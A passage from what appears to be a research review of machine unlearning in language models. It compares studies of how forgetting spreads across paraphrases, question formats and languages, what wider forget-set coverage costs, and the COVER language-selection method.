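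Zhang and colleagues conclude that unlearning seems to work by disrupting the model's focus on the words that support the correct answer. Their comparison cannot show that this disruption causes the forgetting. They compute the key tokens for whatever answer the model gives, so when the answer changes from "6.5 per cent" to "7 per cent", the key tokens might differ only because the answer does. Focus also often changes without forgetting, as it did in about half of the Harry Potter cases where the model still answered correctly.

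The gap is smallest on WMDP, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its multiple-choice format. The fixed options limit the model's replies, so it relies less on words related to the knowledge. If so, weakening the links from those words would harm multiple-choice answers less than others. This would also explain why a paraphrase can recover a fact, since the model may reach the answer through new words whose links are still intact. The main comparison does not vary question form, so both explanations remain untested.

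Zhang and colleagues also point out that the loss penalises every token alike. In the question "When did Samuel Paty get killed?", only the name and "killed" relate to the fact, while "when", "did" and "get" occur in countless other questions. When they ran unlearning for too long, the model ignored the whole prompt and produced nonsense. They attribute this to penalties on common words, which would damage its ability to handle questions in general. Stronger training on the same strings can therefore ruin general ability instead of extending forgetting to other forms.

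### How the model first learned the fact

The original training data also affect how well unlearning transfers. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, taught models the same invented facts in one wording or in three, then unlearned some of them. They used two datasets:

- Eval-DU+ has 862 facts about the families and lives of 100 fictitious people, written as statements such as "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father." The forget set covers 100 of these facts, chosen at random.
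- TOFU+ uses TOFU's 200 authors and its question-and-answer format. The forget set covers the 40 facts about two authors.

They applied gradient ascent and task vectors in six configurations, using each method with three kinds of forget text: the exact sentences from training, one new description per fact, or three new descriptions per fact. They then tested each fact with a description that neither the training nor the unlearning had used, so the scores measure how far forgetting spreads to new wording.

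Wu and colleagues ran each configuration at increasing strength. At each strength, they divided the average scores on the facts to forget and the facts to keep by their values before unlearning. Norm-AUC is the area under the curve of the second ratio plotted against the first. A value of 0.5 means the model loses both groups of facts at the same rate, and 1 would mean it forgets the chosen facts without losing any of the others. In each cell of the table, the first number is for models taught with one wording and the second for models taught with three.

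| Method and forget text | Llama-2-7B, Eval-DU+ | Llama-3-8B, Eval-DU+ | Gemma-2-2B, Eval-DU+ | Llama-2-7B, TOFU+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, exact text | 0.59 / 0.55 | 0.55 / 0.62 | 0.52 / 0.60 | 0.65 / 0.62 |
| Gradient ascent, one new description | 0.62 / 0.63 | 0.60 / 0.61 | 0.57 / 0.63 | 0.59 / 0.63 |
| Gradient ascent, three new descriptions | 0.63 / 0.64 | 0.62 / 0.60 | 0.61 / 0.65 | 0.59 / 0.64 |
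| Task vectors, exact text | 0.57 / 0.65 | 0.62 / 0.68 | 0.60 / 0.70 | 0.54 / 0.58 |
| Task vectors, one new description | 0.62 / 0.62 | 0.63 / 0.59 | 0.59 / 0.65 | 0.59 / 0.64 |
| Task vectors, three new descriptions | 0.69 / 0.72 | 0.68 / 0.66 | 0.66 / 0.67 | 0.59 / 0.65 |

Models taught with three wordings did better in 18 of the 24 comparisons and equally well in one. The advantage is small, with an average Norm-AUC of 0.63 compared with 0.61. It is clearest for Gemma and weakest for Llama-3-8B, which did worse with three wordings in half the configurations.

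Learning a fact, like unlearning it, depends on the wording used in training. Before any unlearning, Llama-2-7B gave the Eval-DU+ facts a probability of 0.95 in the sentences it had trained on, but only 0.47 in new ones. Training with three wordings raised the score on new sentences to 0.68. On TOFU+, the scores on new wordings were only 0.12 and 0.16, so its Norm-AUC values are based on very little measurable knowledge.

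In the published version of their paper, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) varied the wording of the two groups of facts separately. The table averages Norm-AUC over gradient ascent and task vectors, each with one or three new descriptions.

| Wordings used in the original training | Llama-2-7B, Eval-DU+ | Gemma-2-2B, Eval-DU+ | Llama-2-7B, TOFU+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for every fact | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
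| Three for facts to forget, one for facts to keep | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| One for facts to forget, three for facts to keep | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Three for every fact | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.64 |

Teaching a fact in several wordings makes that fact harder to unlearn, and the overall benefit reported earlier comes from the facts that the model should keep. Norm-AUC compares these facts with the ones to be forgotten, so it rises if the retained facts become more resistant to damage, even if the others are no easier to forget. Using three wordings also tripled the number of training examples over the same number of passes, so some of the effect may come from repetition rather than variety. Wu and colleagues suggest that varied wording leads the model to store knowledge in a more structured way, but they leave the mechanism to future work.

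How selectively a fact can be unlearned also depends on the text around it in training. When the training data blended all the facts about a person into one paragraph, removing individual facts from Eval-DU+ gave Norm-AUC values of 0.45 to 0.56 across the same configurations, so unlearning barely distinguished the targeted facts from their neighbours. Removing everything about a person gave 0.55 to 0.59. When the paragraph stated each fact in its own sentence, the values for individual facts rose to between 0.57 and 0.69.

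Wu and colleagues attribute the poor results to shared wording, which ties the facts to forget to those to keep. Models learn about famous people mostly from paragraphs with such shared wording, which may make unlearning more dependent on the form of the question. The retrieval step that begins with a person's name is used for every form of a question, but it may also be used for many facts that the developer wants to keep. A retain loss would then discourage changes to that step, so unlearning would instead change parts of the network used only for the trained form. None of these experiments tests that explanation directly.

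### Facts that survive as statements

Questions can also fail to retrieve a fact from a model that wasn't trained with an unlearning loss. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one after another, such as that the metal Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. In one condition, the model trained on a single statement of each fact in two fixed formats. In the other, it trained on 24 varied examples of each fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences.

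After learning the twentieth fact, the model correctly answered 1 per cent of questions about the earlier facts if it had learned them all from repeated statements, and 46 per cent if it had learned them from varied examples. But the repeated statements remained much more likely than before training. Over three training runs, the model failed every question about a fact learned from repeated statements in 54 cases. In these cases, a median of 69 per cent of the gain in the statement's log-probability remained.

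That percentage is a share of the gain in log-probability. If training had raised a statement's log-probability by 10 units, making it about 22,000 times as likely, keeping 69 per cent of that gain would leave it about 1,000 times as likely as in the original model. That is about 22 times less likely than just after training, so later training would have weakened the statement but not nearly erased it.

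The questions seem to have failed because the model had come to answer questions about older facts with recent ones, much as refusal tuning can teach a model to refuse any direct question. Of its 327 incorrect replies about these older facts, 225 (68.8 per cent) contained material from a fact it had learned later. In a separate experiment, O'Neill and colleagues varied how the model learned one early fact and the ten facts after it. Accuracy on the early fact was 8 to 9 per cent when the later facts came as repeated statements and 44 to 48 per cent when they came as varied examples. How the model had learned the early fact made no clear difference.

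This is indirect evidence about unlearning, because no loss in these experiments penalised the old facts. A method that penalises the statement itself could leave much less of it. O'Neill and colleagues tested only one statement per fact and did not show that anyone could recover the forgotten answers. Sequential training also damaged the model more generally. Even with varied examples, its average score on a small set of unrelated tests fell from 81.0 to 62.3 per cent, so some of the failures may come from a weaker general ability to answer questions.

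Neither these results nor those of Wu and colleagues establish whether a model stores one copy of a fact that can be retrieved through several query forms, or separate copies tied to different forms. Either way, unlearning could block the trained form and leave the others working.

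## How does leakage fall as the forget set covers more forms, and what does that cost?

If unlearning can block the trained form and leave the others working, the obvious remedy is to add more forms to the forget set. Ye and colleagues note that current methods typically train on only one. The available experiments suggest that wider coverage lowers leakage, but that each new form eventually helps less on average. Results on the drawbacks of wider coverage conflict, largely because the experiments hold different things constant.

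### Why returns should shrink

Let T(s, t) be the share of the leakage in test form t that disappears when a model unlearns in form s. A value of 1 means that all of it disappears, and 0 means that none does. Suppose that each test form benefits only from the trained form that matches it best. The coverage of a set S of trained forms, averaged over n test forms, is then

coverage(S) = (1/n) · Σ_t max_{s in S} T(s, t)

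The average leakage that remains is 1 minus this number.

This example uses invented transfer values for the five forms of the Stephen King question. Training on the direct question transfers 1.0 to itself, 0.8 to the paraphrase, 0.6 to the cloze, 0.1 to multiple choice and 0.2 to the spelled-out answer. Training on any of the other four forms transfers 1.0 to that form and 0 to the rest. Training on the direct question alone gives an average transfer of (1.0 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.2) / 5 = 0.54.

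| Forms in the forget set (invented values) | Coverage | Gain | Leakage left in the worst form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0.54 | | 0.9 |
| + multiple choice | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.8 |
| + spelled out | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.4 |
| + cloze | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| + paraphrase | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.0 |

Adding a form to the forget set can remove only the leakage that earlier forms left, so returns shrink steadily only if the most useful forms go in first. Multiple choice had 0.9 of its leakage left, so training on it raises average coverage by 0.9 / 5 = 0.18. The paraphrase had only 0.2 left. If the developer had added it second, coverage would have risen only from 0.54 to 0.58, and the larger gains would have come later.

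The last column shows the worst leakage across forms, which matters more than the average when someone tries every form until one works. Adding multiple choice lowers the worst leakage only from 0.9 to 0.8, because the forget set still doesn't cover the spelled-out form. Adding the next form halves it. A later form can therefore lower the worst leakage a lot even when it lowers the average less than earlier forms did.

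The example's best-match rule also ignores the possibility that two trained forms together weaken a third more than either does alone. In addition, the example assumes that the method can train fully on every form, but with a fixed number of updates, each form gets fewer as the set grows.

### From one paraphrase to eight

*Recover-to-Forget* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of paraphrases per target from one to eight. Its method uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to add a small set of weights to the model, Mistral-7B, then computes a gradient on those weights for each paraphrase and averages the gradients. A separately trained network uses the average to estimate how to change all the model's weights, and the method makes a single update in that direction.

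Liu and colleagues ran the experiment on the unlearning benchmarks RWKU, WMDP, MUSE and WaterDrum. Forgetting rose almost steadily with the number of paraphrases on all four, while performance on unrelated material stayed flat or improved slightly. They describe the gains as smaller on MUSE and WaterDrum, the larger datasets, and suggest that this is because these datasets already present each fact in varied contexts.

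Averaging gradients gives a second reason to expect diminishing returns from adding paraphrases. Suppose each paraphrase's gradient has one part common to all wordings and one specific to its own, and the specific parts are independent and equally large. Averaging N gradients keeps the common part and divides the squared length of the unwanted specific part by N. The second paraphrase therefore removes half of the original squared length, while the eighth removes only 1/7 − 1/8 of it, which is less than 2 per cent.

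Liu and colleagues give exact figures for a simpler baseline that updates only the LoRA weights, using either one wording or several (five by default). In the table, forgetting is the share of target prompts that no longer produce the original answer, and utility is performance on other material. Relearning is how far the answer returns after further training on a few paraphrases, so lower is better. Values are percentages, with one wording first and several second.

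| Dataset | Forgetting | Utility | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWKU | 68.2 / 74.9 | 95.3 / 94.8 | 38.9 / 30.3 |
| WMDP | 65.7 / 71.5 | 94.7 / 94.2 | 41.2 / 33.7 |
| MUSE | 62.0 / 69.2 | 93.1 / 92.8 | 43.0 / 35.2 |
| WaterDrum | 66.5 / 73.8 | 94.0 / 93.7 | 39.5 / 31.0 |

Using several wordings improved forgetting by 6 to 7 points. It lowered utility by 0.3 to 0.5, about as much as scores varied between repeated runs, and increased the time per deletion on RWKU only from 2.3 to 2.5 seconds. Forgetting improved slightly more on MUSE and WaterDrum than on the other two datasets, so the claim that larger datasets benefit less does not hold for this baseline.

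Liu and colleagues count success on the target prompts and do not report leakage separately for unseen wordings or formats, so these results are limited evidence about leakage. The extra paraphrases may only have strengthened forgetting on the targeted questions.

The paraphrases are also loose. For the fact that Paris is the capital of France, one paraphrase is "Paris is the capital of which country?" This reverses the question, so the answer becomes France, but the method pairs every paraphrase with the same target answer. The WMDP row needs particular caution because the study describes the benchmark as memorised sentence pairs from Wikipedia, whereas the published WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions.

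### New wordings or more repetitions?

Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) tested unseen wordings in *Unlearning That Lasts*. Their forget set has 100 questions about five lesser-known historical events, such as the Cod Wars between Britain and Iceland. They trained Llama-3.2-3B either for 60 passes over the original questions or for 10 passes over the originals and five paraphrases of each. Both conditions present each fact 60 times, so the comparison shows whether repetition or variety works better for the same amount of training.

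The test gives the model 15 paraphrases of each question, written by other language models, both on their own and after three questions and answers on retained facts. A fact counts as leaked if any of these attempts succeeds. The table shows the results with repetition first and paraphrases second. The win rate compares the unlearned model's replies to general instructions with the original model's, and 0.5 means equal quality. JensUn, the study's proposed method, uses a bounded loss to train the model towards the reply "No idea" and keeps its predictions on the retain set close to the original model's.

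| Method | Facts leaked (%) | Retained questions answered (%) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 76 | 60.1 | 0.50 |
| Gradient difference | 0 / 2 | 48.8 / 46.8 | 0.21 / 0.18 |
| NPO | 3 / 6 | 14.1 / 44.8 | 0.12 / 0.20 |
| SimNPO | 29 / 32 | 45.4 / 50.4 | 0.12 / 0.09 |
| JensUn | 0 / 0 | 50.4 / 56.0 | 0.48 / 0.49 |

Paraphrases made little difference to forgetting. The largest change was three facts out of 100, and it was towards less forgetting. Paraphrases had a larger effect on the retained questions, especially with NPO, where the model answered 44.8 per cent of them after training with paraphrases and 14.1 per cent after repetition. However, Singh and colleagues paraphrased the retain set as well as the forget set, so the improvement may come from the more varied retain questions.

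The table omits gradient ascent and RMU. Gradient ascent ruined the model in both conditions. Four of RMU's five reported scores with paraphrases are identical to those from a run without paraphrases at a higher learning rate, so the apparent effect of paraphrases on RMU may come from the learning rate.

Long unlearning training on a single wording can evidently reduce leakage under other wordings, including cloze sentences. Before unlearning, the model completed 65 per cent of the cloze versions correctly. After 60 passes over the original questions, that fell to 0 per cent with gradient difference and JensUn, 1 per cent with NPO and 27 per cent with SimNPO, the same as on the paraphrases. Adding the cloze versions to the test exposed only one more fact, for NPO.

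This differs from the TOFU results of Joshi and colleagues, where much more knowledge remained accessible through cloze sentences than through direct questions. They stopped training once scores on direct questions had fallen to the pretrained level, while Singh and colleagues trained for much longer. Longer training may therefore make up for covering fewer forms, up to a point, but it often removes much of the knowledge the model should keep. After repetition, NPO leaked almost nothing but also lost three quarters of the retained answers, so part of its forgetting may be general damage. JensUn lost far fewer, which suggests that the trade-off also depends on the loss function.

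After short training, models still leaked a good deal under paraphrase. Singh and colleagues trained models for five passes without paraphrases and found that accuracy was up to 43 points higher on the full set of attempts than on the single original question. Most of that increase would occur without unlearning, since the original model's accuracy rose by 31 points on the same test. At most 12 points are specific to unlearned models.

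### One, three and six languages

The most detailed measurements of coverage come from Skow and colleagues, who treated languages as forms. They tested three model families on three groups of six languages. For each of the nine combinations, they fine-tuned a model on TOFU in all six languages, then used SimNPO to unlearn the 10 per cent split in some or all of them. Their usual stopping rule requires unlearning to close at least 95 per cent of the average gap to the retain-only model in the trained languages, and they used it here too. They then asked about the facts in all six languages, with the answer in the same language as the question.

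The table shows averages over the nine models. Full leakage is the share of replies to the forget questions that contain every part of the correct answer, and gibberish is the share of those replies that are unreadable or degenerate. Retain damage is the fall in the average probability of correct answers to retained questions.

| Languages in the forget set | Full leakage | Gibberish | Retain damage |
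|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 0.553 | 0.031 | 0.129 |
| Best set of three | 0.196 | 0.129 | 0.105 |
| All six | 0.137 | 0.169 | 0.130 |

Going from one language to three lowered full leakage by 0.357, or about 0.18 per added language. Going from three to six lowered it by another 0.059, or about 0.02 per language. Gibberish rose less per added language in the second step (0.013, compared with 0.049 in the first), but it rose more relative to the drop in leakage. Each leaked reply avoided came with about 0.27 additional gibberish replies in the first step and 0.68 in the second.

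The bend in this curve is probably too sharp. Skow and colleagues tried all 20 possible sets of three languages, and the middle row shows the best one under a constraint on retained facts, which partly explains its low retain damage. An arbitrary set would probably leak more, so leakage would fall less in the first step and more in the second.

Their averages over all sets of each size avoid this problem. These averages measure residual access in the untrained languages only. Across the nine models, average residual access was 0.82 after unlearning in one language, 0.59 after two and 0.36 after three. Unlearning in the first language lowered it by 0.18, the second by another 0.24 and the third by another 0.22.

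These gains do not shrink, which contradicts the best-match rule of the invented example. If each untrained language benefited only from its closest trained language, a second or third language should on average help it less than the first did. The trained languages seem to reinforce one another. Joint training may also take more updates to meet the stopping rule, which would give forgetting more time to spread. These figures come from a single ordering of the training data. Over five orderings, the average for three languages was 0.41, so the third language may have added less than 0.22, though the one- and two-language averages come from only the first ordering.

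Returns do shrink on the average over all six languages, because each new language leaves fewer untrained ones to improve. The stopping rule allows an average residual access of up to 0.05 in the trained languages. Using that limit for them and the measured averages for the others gives the following values:

- one language: (1 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.82) / 6 = 0.69
- two languages: (2 × 0.05 + 4 × 0.59) / 6 = 0.41
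- three languages: (3 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.36) / 6 = 0.21
- six languages: 0.05

Adding a second language lowers the overall average by 0.28, the third lowers it by another 0.20, and the last three by about 0.05 each. This curve bends more gently than the one for full leakage, and it doesn't depend on choosing a best set.

Even with all six languages in the forget set, 13.7 per cent of replies still gave the full answer. Part of this may be guessing, since Singh and colleagues point out that many TOFU questions need only a yes or no. The table has no row for a retain-only model to compare against. Residual access can also stay low while some answers leak in full, because it averages probabilities and a few answers can remain very likely.

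Languages are only a proxy for task formats. Translating both the question and the answer changes nearly all the tokens, so a translation is more like the spelled-out form than like a paraphrase. The experiment includes nothing comparable to multiple choice, where the correct output is a letter. The curve for formats may have the same general shape, but the numbers could differ.

### Several question formats in one forget set

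No published experiment appears to have started with a forget set of direct questions and added paraphrases, cloze sentences and multiple-choice questions one form at a time, measuring leakage and utility at each step. Paul and colleagues always used their four formats together, so their results do not show what each one adds.

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* provides the closest comparison, using two datasets to train Llama-3.2-3B to forget 25 facts about the Challenger disaster. The narrower one, LKF*, derives from the historical questions of Singh and colleagues. The broader one, SUITE, covers each fact with direct and reverse questions, including paraphrases and fill-in-the-blank versions, but has no multiple-choice questions.

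The table gives percentages for the narrower dataset first and SUITE second. Leakage is the share of facts that at least one test query reveals, so each fact counts for 4 percentage points.

| Method | Leakage, any query | Leakage, reverse questions | Retained questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 100 | 100 | 51.1 |
| Gradient difference | 16 / 4 | 8 / 0 | 23.8 / 45.2 |
| NPO | 96 / 12 | 92 / 0 | 40.8 / 39.8 |
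| PDU | 92 / 36 | 92 / 24 | 39.5 / 46.8 |
| RMU | 100 / 100 | 100 / 96 | 46.9 / 49.8 |
| JensUn | 12 / 0 | 12 / 0 | 45.7 / 49.1 |

With NPO, training on SUITE instead of the narrower dataset cut the number of leaked facts from 24 to 3. Most of this change came from reverse questions, which give the answer and ask for the topic. These questions exposed 23 facts after training on the narrower dataset and none after training on SUITE. This agrees with the invented example, in which leakage can fall most on the form that the old forget set handled worst. RMU still leaked 24 of the 25 facts through reverse questions after training on them, so adding a form to the forget set does not guarantee that a method will stop leaking through it.

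The benefit also extended to indirect questions, which neither name the disaster nor appear in SUITE's training data. Training on SUITE instead of the narrower dataset reduced the number of facts that leaked through indirect but not direct questions from three to one with NPO, from three to two with PDU, and from 19 to 15 with RMU. These are small changes on a single topic.

SUITE changes the retain set as well as the query forms. Its retain set includes other facts about the shuttle, questions that use the word "Challenger" in another sense, and questions phrased like the forget questions. This change probably explains much of the improvement on retained questions, such as the rise from 23.8 to 45.2 per cent with gradient difference. It may also have affected forgetting, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of covering more query forms.

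### When does wider coverage cost ability?

The studies seem to disagree about utility. In *Recover-to-Forget*, using several wordings lowered utility by at most half a point. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, paraphrases left three of the four methods in the table with more retained knowledge. Skow and colleagues, by contrast, state that unlearning in every language increases damage to retained facts. Their figures support this only when all six languages are compared with the best set of three. Retain damage was 0.130 with all six languages and 0.129 with English alone, while gibberish clearly increased.

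Differences in what each study held constant explain much of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues make one update however many paraphrases they average, and Singh and colleagues present each fact 60 times in both conditions. In these two studies, new wordings replace repetition. Skow and colleagues keep training until the model has forgotten the facts in every language of the forget set, so each added language demands more forgetting. Wider coverage therefore probably has little downside when it redistributes a fixed amount of training, and more when the developer insists on near-complete forgetting in every form.

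The measures differ too. The gibberish in Skow and colleagues' table occurs in replies to the forget questions, where the model should not give the answer anyway. A clean refusal would be better, but gibberish there is less harmful than gibberish everywhere. Liu and colleagues report accuracy on unrelated material, so their measure would not detect gibberish in replies to the forget questions.

Comparisons of how much unlearning damages a model also need to hold the level of forgetting equal, because almost any method causes more forgetting and more damage at stronger settings. When Singh and colleagues raised SimNPO's learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 without changing the forget set, leaked facts fell from 29 to 8 per cent, and accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell from 58.0 to 46.4 per cent. If they had used the lower rate for a narrow forget set and the higher rate for a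 broad one, the broader coverage would have appeared to cause both changes. A method can also seem harmless because it has barely made the model forget anything.

The large NPO difference in Singh and colleagues' results remains after a rough correction of this kind. With paraphrases, NPO leaked 6 per cent of the facts and answered 44.8 per cent of the retained questions. Without them, it leaked 3 per cent at the same learning rate and 11 per cent at a lower one, and answered 16.4 and 24.8 per cent, respectively, of a different set of retained questions. Interpolating between those two runs to 6 per cent leakage gives about 20 per cent of retained questions answered, far below 44.8. Weaker forgetting therefore does not explain the advantage, although the paraphrased retain set might.

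One also has to choose the forms on which to match forgetting. Skow and colleagues match it on the trained languages. This is fair for comparing two methods on the same forget set, but it favours a narrow forget set in a comparison of side effects, because the model has forgotten less overall. Before unlearning, their nine models gave full answers to about 91 per cent of the questions in a capability check. If that also holds for the forget questions, English-only unlearning removed about 36 points of full leakage and six-language unlearning about 77, for almost the same damage to retained facts. Per answer forgotten, six-language unlearning did less than half as much damage to retained facts but produced about two and a half times as much gibberish.

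How many languages the forget set should cover therefore depends on what the developer wants to protect. Adding the last three languages prevented about 6 full leaks per 100 replies but produced 4 more gibberish replies. Compared with the best set of three, it also lowered the average probability of retained answers by 2.5 points. That tradeoff may be worthwhile for someone's medical history but not for harmless trivia. For a secret that people will try to extract, the average reduction in leaks understates the benefit, because an attacker can use a language that the forget set left out. When the forget set covered three arbitrarily chosen languages, residual access in the others still averaged around 0.4, compared with at most 0.05 when it covered every language.

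## Which forms should go into a forget set that cannot hold them all?

Wang and colleagues say that writing out every paraphrase of the forget examples is labour-intensive and impractical. Translations and new task formats would add to the work. A developer therefore has to choose some forms and rely on forgetting to spread to the rest. Skow and colleagues study this choice for languages. Their method, COVER, picks a few languages for the forget set so that unlearning in them should also reach the others.

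### How COVER chooses languages

COVER assumes that forgetting will spread from one language to another if the model represents the same question similarly in both. It checks this similarity on harmless questions about retained facts, so the developer can choose the languages before translating the facts to forget. For TOFU, it uses two separate groups of 100 retained examples. The procedure has five steps:

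1. Run the model, before unlearning, on each question in every candidate language, and record the hidden state (the vector of activations) at the last token of the prompt in each layer.
2. Compare a question in one language, the source, with its translation in another, the target. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two hidden states, averaged over the layers.
3. Compare the same source question with all the other questions in the target language, and keep the highest similarity.
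4. Subtract the result of step 3 from that of step 2 to get the question's margin, then average the margins over all questions. Call this average M(s→t) for source s and target t.
5. Score every possible set of source languages by how well it covers the languages left out, and choose the set with the highest score.

Suppose an English question has a similarity of 0.80 with its Spanish translation and 0.65 with the closest other Spanish question. Its margin is the difference, 0.15. Without the subtraction, two languages could look well matched just because the model gives all short questions similar hidden states, regardless of their meaning.

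In the simpler version of COVER, the score of a set S that leaves out m languages is

score(S) = (1/m) · Σ_{t not in S} max_{s in S} M(s→t)

This is the best-match rule from the invented Stephen King example, but with margins instead of measured transfer. The next table gives invented margins for four languages, of which a developer can choose two. We assume each margin is the same in both directions.

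| | Spanish | Hindi | Nepali |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Spanish | | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Hindi | | | 0.20 |

English and Hindi score higher as a forget set than English and Spanish, the two languages with the highest average margins (0.18 and 0.17). English and Hindi cover Spanish at 0.30 and Nepali at 0.20, for a score of 0.25. English and Spanish cover Hindi at 0.15 and Nepali at 0.10, for a score of 0.125. Adding Spanish gains little because English already covers it well.

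The best-match rule does not account for the reinforcement between trained languages described in the previous section. Lizzo and Heck (2026) found a similar effect in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*. When they unlearned TOFU facts in all languages but one, forgetting in the omitted language was consistently better than after unlearning in a single language.

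The learned version of COVER allows for this. It scores a language set by a weighted sum of six features of the margins, including the average of each omitted language's two best margins. It learns the weights from the results of 180 earlier combinations of model and language set. Skow and colleagues averaged each result over five orderings of the training data, so the weights are based on 900 unlearning runs.

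### How much the choice matters

Skow and colleagues tested all 20 possible sets of three languages on the same nine models they used to compare one, three and six languages. The table shows residual access in the three omitted languages, averaged over the three model families.

| Group of six languages | Best set | Average set | Worst set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied scripts (English, Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Spanish, Chinese) | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
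| Low-resource (English, Arabic, Hausa, Hindi, Nepali, Swahili) | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Latin script (English, German, Indonesian, Swahili, Turkish, Vietnamese) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.40 |

In the low-resource group, the worst set left about twice as much residual access as the best in every model family. Some of that gap is luck, because the best and worst sets were identified by their results. To check this, Skow and colleagues picked the best set on four orderings of the training data and tested it on the fifth. With two new forget sets, the chosen set beat the average set in all 30 tests, by 0.06 to 0.11 on average, depending on the model and forget set.

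They then used COVER to choose languages for the same two forget sets, A and B, of 400 question-and-answer pairs each. Neither set had been used to learn COVER's weights. The last column shows an alternative that needs no similarity scores, which is to reuse the set of languages that worked best on an earlier forget set.

| Model and forget set | Average set | COVER | Reduction | Earlier best set |
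|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya, A | 0.39 | 0.29 | 27.3% | 0.32 |
| Aya, B | 0.37 | 0.27 | 26.9% | 0.27 |
| Qwen, A | 0.50 | 0.43 | 13.5% | 0.44 |
| Qwen, B | 0.47 | 0.41 | 13.0% | 0.43 |
| Llama, A | 0.49 | 0.45 | 7.8% | 0.37 |
| Llama, B | 0.50 | 0.42 | 15.0% | 0.42 |

COVER lowered residual access by 7.8 to 27.3 per cent compared with choosing at random. The lowest figure may be noise, since the gain of 0.04 had a standard deviation of 0.07 across the five orderings. On that forget set, reusing the earlier best set worked much better. Learning the weights also added little here, since the simpler version chose the same languages for Aya and Qwen and did almost as well for Llama.

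The learned weights helped more on LUME, a benchmark that includes short stories and biographies. For Qwen on one group of LUME documents, the learned version selected English, Japanese and Russian, which was the best of the 20 sets in both training runs. It reduced residual access from 0.41 to 0.32, or by 21.3 per cent, compared with 3.9 per cent for the simpler version. This is a single forget set, so it is weak evidence that the learned version is generally better.

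### Three strong languages can make a weak set

The individual results for the group with varied scripts show why a developer can't simply pick the languages that work best alone. In the first ordering of the training data, Japanese was the worst single language in all three model families, yet the best set of three always included it. For Aya and Qwen, the best set was Arabic, Japanese and Spanish, and the worst was English, Spanish and Chinese.

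A likely reason is that unlearning in the other languages transfers poorly to Japanese. Unlearning in Japanese may have little effect on the other languages, but without it the facts would remain accessible in Japanese. For the same reason, multiple choice was added before the paraphrase in the previous section's invented example.

Skow and colleagues also compared COVER with the three strongest single languages. Finding those takes 18 preliminary runs per model and a translation of the forget set into all six languages. Each cell below lists the average for three arbitrary sets, then the value for the three strongest single languages, then the value for COVER. All values are percentages of the models' replies across the six languages, or across five for Qwen's and Llama's retained facts.

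| Model | Full leakage | Retained facts answered | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya | 29.4 / 29.8 / 25.6 | 69.5 / 70.3 / 71.4 | 1.5 / 4.1 / 4.4 |
| Qwen | 27.3 / 25.2 / 25.2 | 75.2 / 72.9 / 71.6 | 2.4 / 1.7 / 2.9 |
| Llama | 28.5 / 32.4 / 25.7 | 73.8 / 74.1 / 79.6 | 11.1 / 7.1 / 9.3 |

The three strongest languages did worse than arbitrary sets on Llama, about the same on Aya and slightly better on Qwen. COVER leaked less than the three strongest languages on Aya and Llama and tied with them on Qwen. The tie is surprising because the strongest languages for Qwen were English, Spanish and Chinese, the worst set by residual access in the first ordering. Choosing languages by average probability evidently does not always reduce the number of complete answers a model leaks.

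COVER's effect on retained facts varied. Compared with the arbitrary sets, it raised the share of these facts that Llama answered by 5.8 points and lowered Qwen's share by 3.6 points. On LUME, it lowered the probability of retained answers by 1.3 points more than the average set did. Every model also produced gibberish more often with COVER than with the three strongest languages.

Skow and colleagues tried to improve the chosen sets further by weighting their languages unequally in the forget loss. They measured how closely the loss gradients for the same harmless question align across languages, then gave more weight to the training languages that best matched the least-covered omitted language. For Qwen trained in English, Arabic and Japanese, this cut full leakage from 34.3 to 29.6 per cent. Swapping the weights for Arabic and Japanese still cut it to 30.9 per cent, so most of the gain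 did not depend on which of the two got the larger weight. For Llama, the calculated weights reduced leakage from 31.8 to 26.3 per cent, but gibberish rose from 5.7 to 18.5 per cent.

### News documents

COVER's benefits were much smaller on real text. Skow and colleagues used 100 news documents from the LORELEI collection, with human translations in eight languages. When prompts started at the beginning of a document, COVER reduced residual access in the omitted languages by 6.1 per cent for Aya and 2.6 per cent for Qwen. When prompts came from the middle, the reductions were 2.0 and 0.9 per cent.

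Those percentages correspond to falls in R of 0.046 and 0.023 for the beginnings of documents, which implies that the average set left residual access of about 0.75 in Aya and 0.89 in Qwen. Forgetting had hardly spread to the omitted languages, so the choice of languages could make little difference. The models' text on retained documents also became less similar to the originals, by 5.6 points for Aya and 1.8 for Qwen on chrF++, a measure of overlapping character sequences and words.

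### The same language in another script

A list of candidate languages is too coarse if it ignores scripts. In the Hindi experiment described earlier, unlearning with Romanised questions barely changed an answer when the question was in Devanagari, so a developer who counted Hindi as covered would have missed the leak.

In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) report a script effect after unlearning in English. Their method, UNLEARN, finds directions in the model's weights associated with the forget set and subtracts them. They use TOFU's statistical test, which checks whether the unlearned model's relative preference for correct and incorrect answers differs from the retain-only model's. A p-value above 0.1 counts as successful forgetting.

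| Model and language | p-value, Roman letters | p-value, native script |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Hindi | 0.174 | 0.040 |
| Aya 23, Hindi | 0.149 | 0.040 |
| Aya 23, Chinese | 0.153 | 0.046 |

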